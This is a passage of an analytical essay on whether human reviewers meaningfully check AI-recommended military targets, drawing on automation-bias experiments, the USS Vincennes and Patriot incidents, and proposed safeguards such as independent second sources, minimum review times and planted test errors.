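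In December 2024, the Washington Post reported that senior Israeli officers had debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. The report gives some support to the officers' concern and suggests that it was not confined to a few critics, but it does not confirm the 20-second figure or the 10% error rate. Amaral told Harding that "we do know" Lavender was wrong in 10% of cases, but the evidence does not justify that certainty.

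Lavender is also a poor guide to American practice. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, the British defence institute, told Harding that he expected US reviewers to spend more than 20 seconds, but he had no measurements.

### Whether reviewers have other information

A reviewer with plenty of time still needs evidence that could show that the recommendation is wrong. According to The Decoder, US officers told the Wall Street Journal that analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence that forces typically collect. Software can go through the rest, but the reviewer then sees mostly what the software has selected.

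Andrew Moore, CENTCOM's first AI adviser, gave an example of how this can go wrong, according to the Young Journalists Club. An officer suspects that a black pickup truck parked near a house is connected with military activity. The officer asks the software for supporting evidence instead of testing the suspicion, and within seconds receives 15,000 items that seem to confirm it. The house may still be the wrong target, even though none of the items are fabricated.

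The 15,000 items might also all repeat one informant's mistake. An officer could guard against this by asking for evidence that the truck belonged to a plumber and tracing the supporting items to their origins.

Language models add the risk of invented information. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter from Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons about a reported case in the Pacific. Special Operations Command Pacific allegedly distributed intelligence containing false information from AI, and forces then aborted an interception. The material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. If the report is right, the false information passed at least one human review before distribution. Forces may have aborted the operation because a later reviewer caught the error, but the senators gave no details.

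The best reply is that such software can also give reviewers more independent information than they had before. An officer who can open a drone video, a radar image and intercepted signals in one place may find a contradiction that an analyst with eight separate systems would miss. The benefit depends on whether the officer can open the original material and whether the software also shows evidence against its own recommendation, because a summary and a score alone give the officer little to check.

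### Experiments on deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. The third premise depends on how strong the bias is among people who review targets.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

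Experience does not always help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, where a person fails to act on a problem because the automation has not pointed it out. An experienced target reviewer might likewise be good at rejecting bad suggestions but slow to notice a danger the software has missed.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting. In a study published in 2024, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario. Participants gave an initial answer, received advice supposedly from either a human analyst or AI, and could then change their answer.

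The participants who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If reviewers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. However, the participants were members of the public who had not trained to identify aircraft.

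In May 2025, researchers gave a similar task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the nine-country study. They concluded that the results went against the fear that AI decision support would necessarily increase accidents.

This finding usefully corrects the idea that everyone defers to machines, but a claim that something "necessarily" happens is easy to refute. With 236 people, a percentage from a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about six points either way. The cadets were also answering a survey rather than working through a list of real targets overnight.

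In an online experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. So a person can distrust a machine's answer and still check less carefully because of it. For targeting, the loss of effort is probably the more serious problem, since the reviewer is supposed to find errors that the software missed.

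Following good advice is sensible, so agreeing with software is not in itself bias. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who accept everything approve all 50 wrong targets. More sceptical reviewers might reject 40 of the wrong targets but also 95 of the valid ones. They would make 105 mistakes instead of 50, but they would prevent 40 wrongful attacks. An experiment that measured only overall accuracy would rank them lower, though most people would rather have them review air strikes.

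The experiments support a moderate version of the third premise. People often follow wrong advice from machines, but how often depends on their experience, the task and how they receive the advice. The experiments didn't measure how officers review real targets, so they don't show how often deferring to a machine led to a wrongful strike in Iran.

### Whether reviewers can refuse

Under US doctrine, commanders can refuse a target, and officers must refuse plainly unlawful orders. It is harder to establish whether reviewers feel free to refuse. They have a reason to approve doubtful cases. If a reviewer rejects a valid target, a missile launcher may escape and colleagues may notice the next day, whereas a reviewer who approves a wrong target may never learn of the mistake, particularly if few people investigate civilian deaths.

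Public statements during the war did not encourage reviewers to refuse targets. At the briefing with Caine, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement". Caine also quoted President Trump's order to begin, which included "No aborts". Both statements are weak evidence about reviewers. The order concerned the operation as a whole and did not prevent reviewers from removing a target from a list, and Hegseth's remark does not show what the rules were or how commanders applied them.

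Members of Congress seem to know little more. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told the news site NOTUS that he was confident a human was in the loop. But a NOTUS headline, *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, suggests that even the committee leaders lacked basic information.

The rate at which reviewers reject recommended targets would be better evidence of whether they exercise judgement than criticism or reassurance. If reviewers rejected 15% of recommendations and their commanders accepted the delay, the reviewers clearly had some power to refuse. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because the software or earlier staff might already have removed the bad targets.

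### The defenders' case

Military leaders reject the claim that machines are deciding whom to attack. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and on what not to shoot and when, Cooper said on 11 March, according to DefenseScoop. At a Pentagon briefing in April, he said people were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). He said AI searches large amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make better decisions before the enemy can react.

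Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made a fuller case to a House subcommittee in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he said that before Project Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny signs of danger. He described the work as repetitive and tiring, and said software could instead alert analysts when something of interest appeared. He attributed the breakthrough to tools built around the way people make decisions, which "amplify human judgment".

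This defence is reasonable because AI-assisted review should be compared with the reviewers that armed forces actually had, rather than with an ideal reviewer who has hours to spare, as critics sometimes do. A tired person who has watched video for fifteen hours may also approve a target without much thought, and nobody can judge evidence in the other 96% of the collection if it goes unseen.

Critics accept Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision, but they want to know what that decision consists of, which his assurance does not explain. Stanley also told the subcommittee that Maven and a second data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". If those timelines included the human review, the review lasted seconds, but if they covered only the search for data, people could still have had plenty of time. In the same statement, he said the time needed to coordinate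 targeting had been cut from weeks to hours, so he was probably describing several different processes.

The claim that AI frees time for checking depends on how commanders use the time saved. Suppose a team needs six hours to find and prepare a target and one hour to check it. Software reduces the six hours to ten minutes. In the same seven hours, the team could:

- prepare one target and check it for almost seven hours,
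- prepare six targets and check each for an hour, or
- prepare 21 targets and check each for ten minutes.

Every way of using the time AI saves involves the same software and a human decision. According to the Young Journalists Club, Moore argued in October that AI's speed should create more opportunity for human judgement, not replace it.

Supporters of military AI, however, often describe an increase in targets. Colonel Yishai Kohn, a planning chief at Israel's defence ministry, told the Wall Street Journal that many possible missions had never happened because "the manpower didn't exist" to assess the intelligence. French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads digital transformation at NATO, said that the number of targets the alliance can nominate through AI is "just skyrocketing". He was describing the tracking of Russia's shadow fleet of tankers, which does not necessarily lead to an attack.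 Neither man said that reviewers now spend longer on each target.

Some military officials share the critics' worry about over-reliance on AI, which they describe with the phrase "The computer said to do this," according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, called the danger of handing decisions to AI a serious concern and the safeguards against it "underinvested". People who want armed forces to use AI can therefore accept much of the critics' argument.

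### Human error and the USS *Vincennes*

Defenders can also point to mistakes that people made without modern AI. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and fired only about seven minutes after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas.

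The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking with weapons control. Its recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to misread the data.

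The *Vincennes* case gives the defenders some support. The crew was wrong about the aircraft even though the recorded data were correct, so software that flagged the contradiction might have saved the airliner. Image matching could not have helped much at that distance, but a simple warning that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough.

The case also supports the critics' view of what judgement requires. The captain had the power to refuse, and he considered the danger before he fired. But he had only minutes to decide, and he depended on reports from a crew who were already expecting an attack. His approval was more than a formality, but it didn't protect the passengers. A human decision made under those conditions may add little safety, whether the bad information comes from a person or a machine.

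The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information from their system, but a crew operating the American Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq War acted on an incorrect classification. The system identified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* notes that experts have linked automation bias to this and other incidents in the war in which Patriot units fired at friendly aircraft.

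Neither case can show whether people with AI make fewer mistakes than people without it. That would require error rates for similar decisions, including unreported occasions when someone stopped a bad attack. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, and treat the organisation's rules and training, the machine's design and the user's habits as causes of automation bias. An armed force can change all three, so remedies are worth considering.

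### Independent checks and hidden recommendations

An independent second check addresses the critics' demand for information from outside the machine. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for five years after becoming law, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill would exempt missile defence, where there is often no time to consult a second source.

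The case for this remedy rests mainly on logic. A second source removes many errors if its own errors have different causes, as the earlier example of two independent looks at a ship showed. But a source without AI isn't necessarily independent or up to date. An old database entry made by an analyst would seem to meet the requirement, although it could be the same record that caused the software's error. A better rule would require a recent source with a different origin.

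The staff time would be manageable. If a person spent half an hour on a second check for each of 13,000 targets, the work would take 6,500 hours. Spread over 38 days, that is about 171 hours a day, or 15 people working 12-hour shifts. Collecting the new evidence would take much more effort, since a drone might have to fly to each site. A ship at sea might also move before the evidence from the second source arrived.

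Another remedy is to hide the software's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in a 2021 experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply showing its suggestion and an explanation. The most effective designs were the least popular with participants, which suggests that busy officers would try to avoid them.

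Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best policy for their fact-checking task was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, with the AI's prediction fully visible. Applying that policy to targeting would be dangerous unless the AI's confidence were reliable, and the Air Force program described in an earlier section was far more confident than accurate. The policy would also remove human approval from the cases where critics fear it is becoming a formality. Their result still suggests that hiding useful information from people can lead to worse decisions.

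In targeting, the reviewer usually knows that the software proposed the target, and hiding the score would not change that. A headquarters could mix the proposed targets with similar objects that the software had not proposed, such as ordinary merchant ships among suspected naval supply vessels, and ask reviewers to judge them all. That would make the first judgement more independent, but reviewers would spend time on objects that nobody intended to attack.

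### Minimum times and logged refusals

A minimum review time would directly prevent 20-second approvals. Reviewing 1,000 targets for at least five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues offers some indirect support for a minimum because one of its designs made people wait, but its main result combined that design with two others, and it involved no military decisions.

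A minimum review time doesn't ensure that reviewers think about the decision, and it could itself become a formality if everyone treats it as a nuisance. It would work better if reviewers also had to answer specific questions, such as when someone last confirmed a building's use. Units under attack would need an exception.

Logged refusals are most informative when the software's error rate is known. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, at least 9% of all recommendations were wrong but approved. A high refusal rate does not prove good judgement, because reviewers might be rejecting correct recommendations. Commanders should avoid setting a quota for refusals, since reviewers could meet it by refusing at random.

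A more direct test is to plant errors. Airport security services already insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In exercises, an armed force could give reviewers a plausible target with an outdated photograph or a contradictory report, then count how many approve it. This would measure deference among the people who review real targets, using the same software they use for that work. It would be too dangerous on a live target list, because a planted error that nobody removed could lead to a real strike.

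There are too few people to run such tests. According to the Young Journalists Club, the US Government Accountability Office reported in October that the Pentagon office's section for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Reviewers also need to stay skilled at doing their work without the software. The Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills, according to the Arms Control Association.

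Congress has begun to look at decision-support software as well as weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports on a House proposal to extend oversight to systems used to plan strikes. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers could start by asking how many people reviewed the 13,000 targets in Iran, how many recommendations they rejected, and how often they opened evidence the software had not selected.
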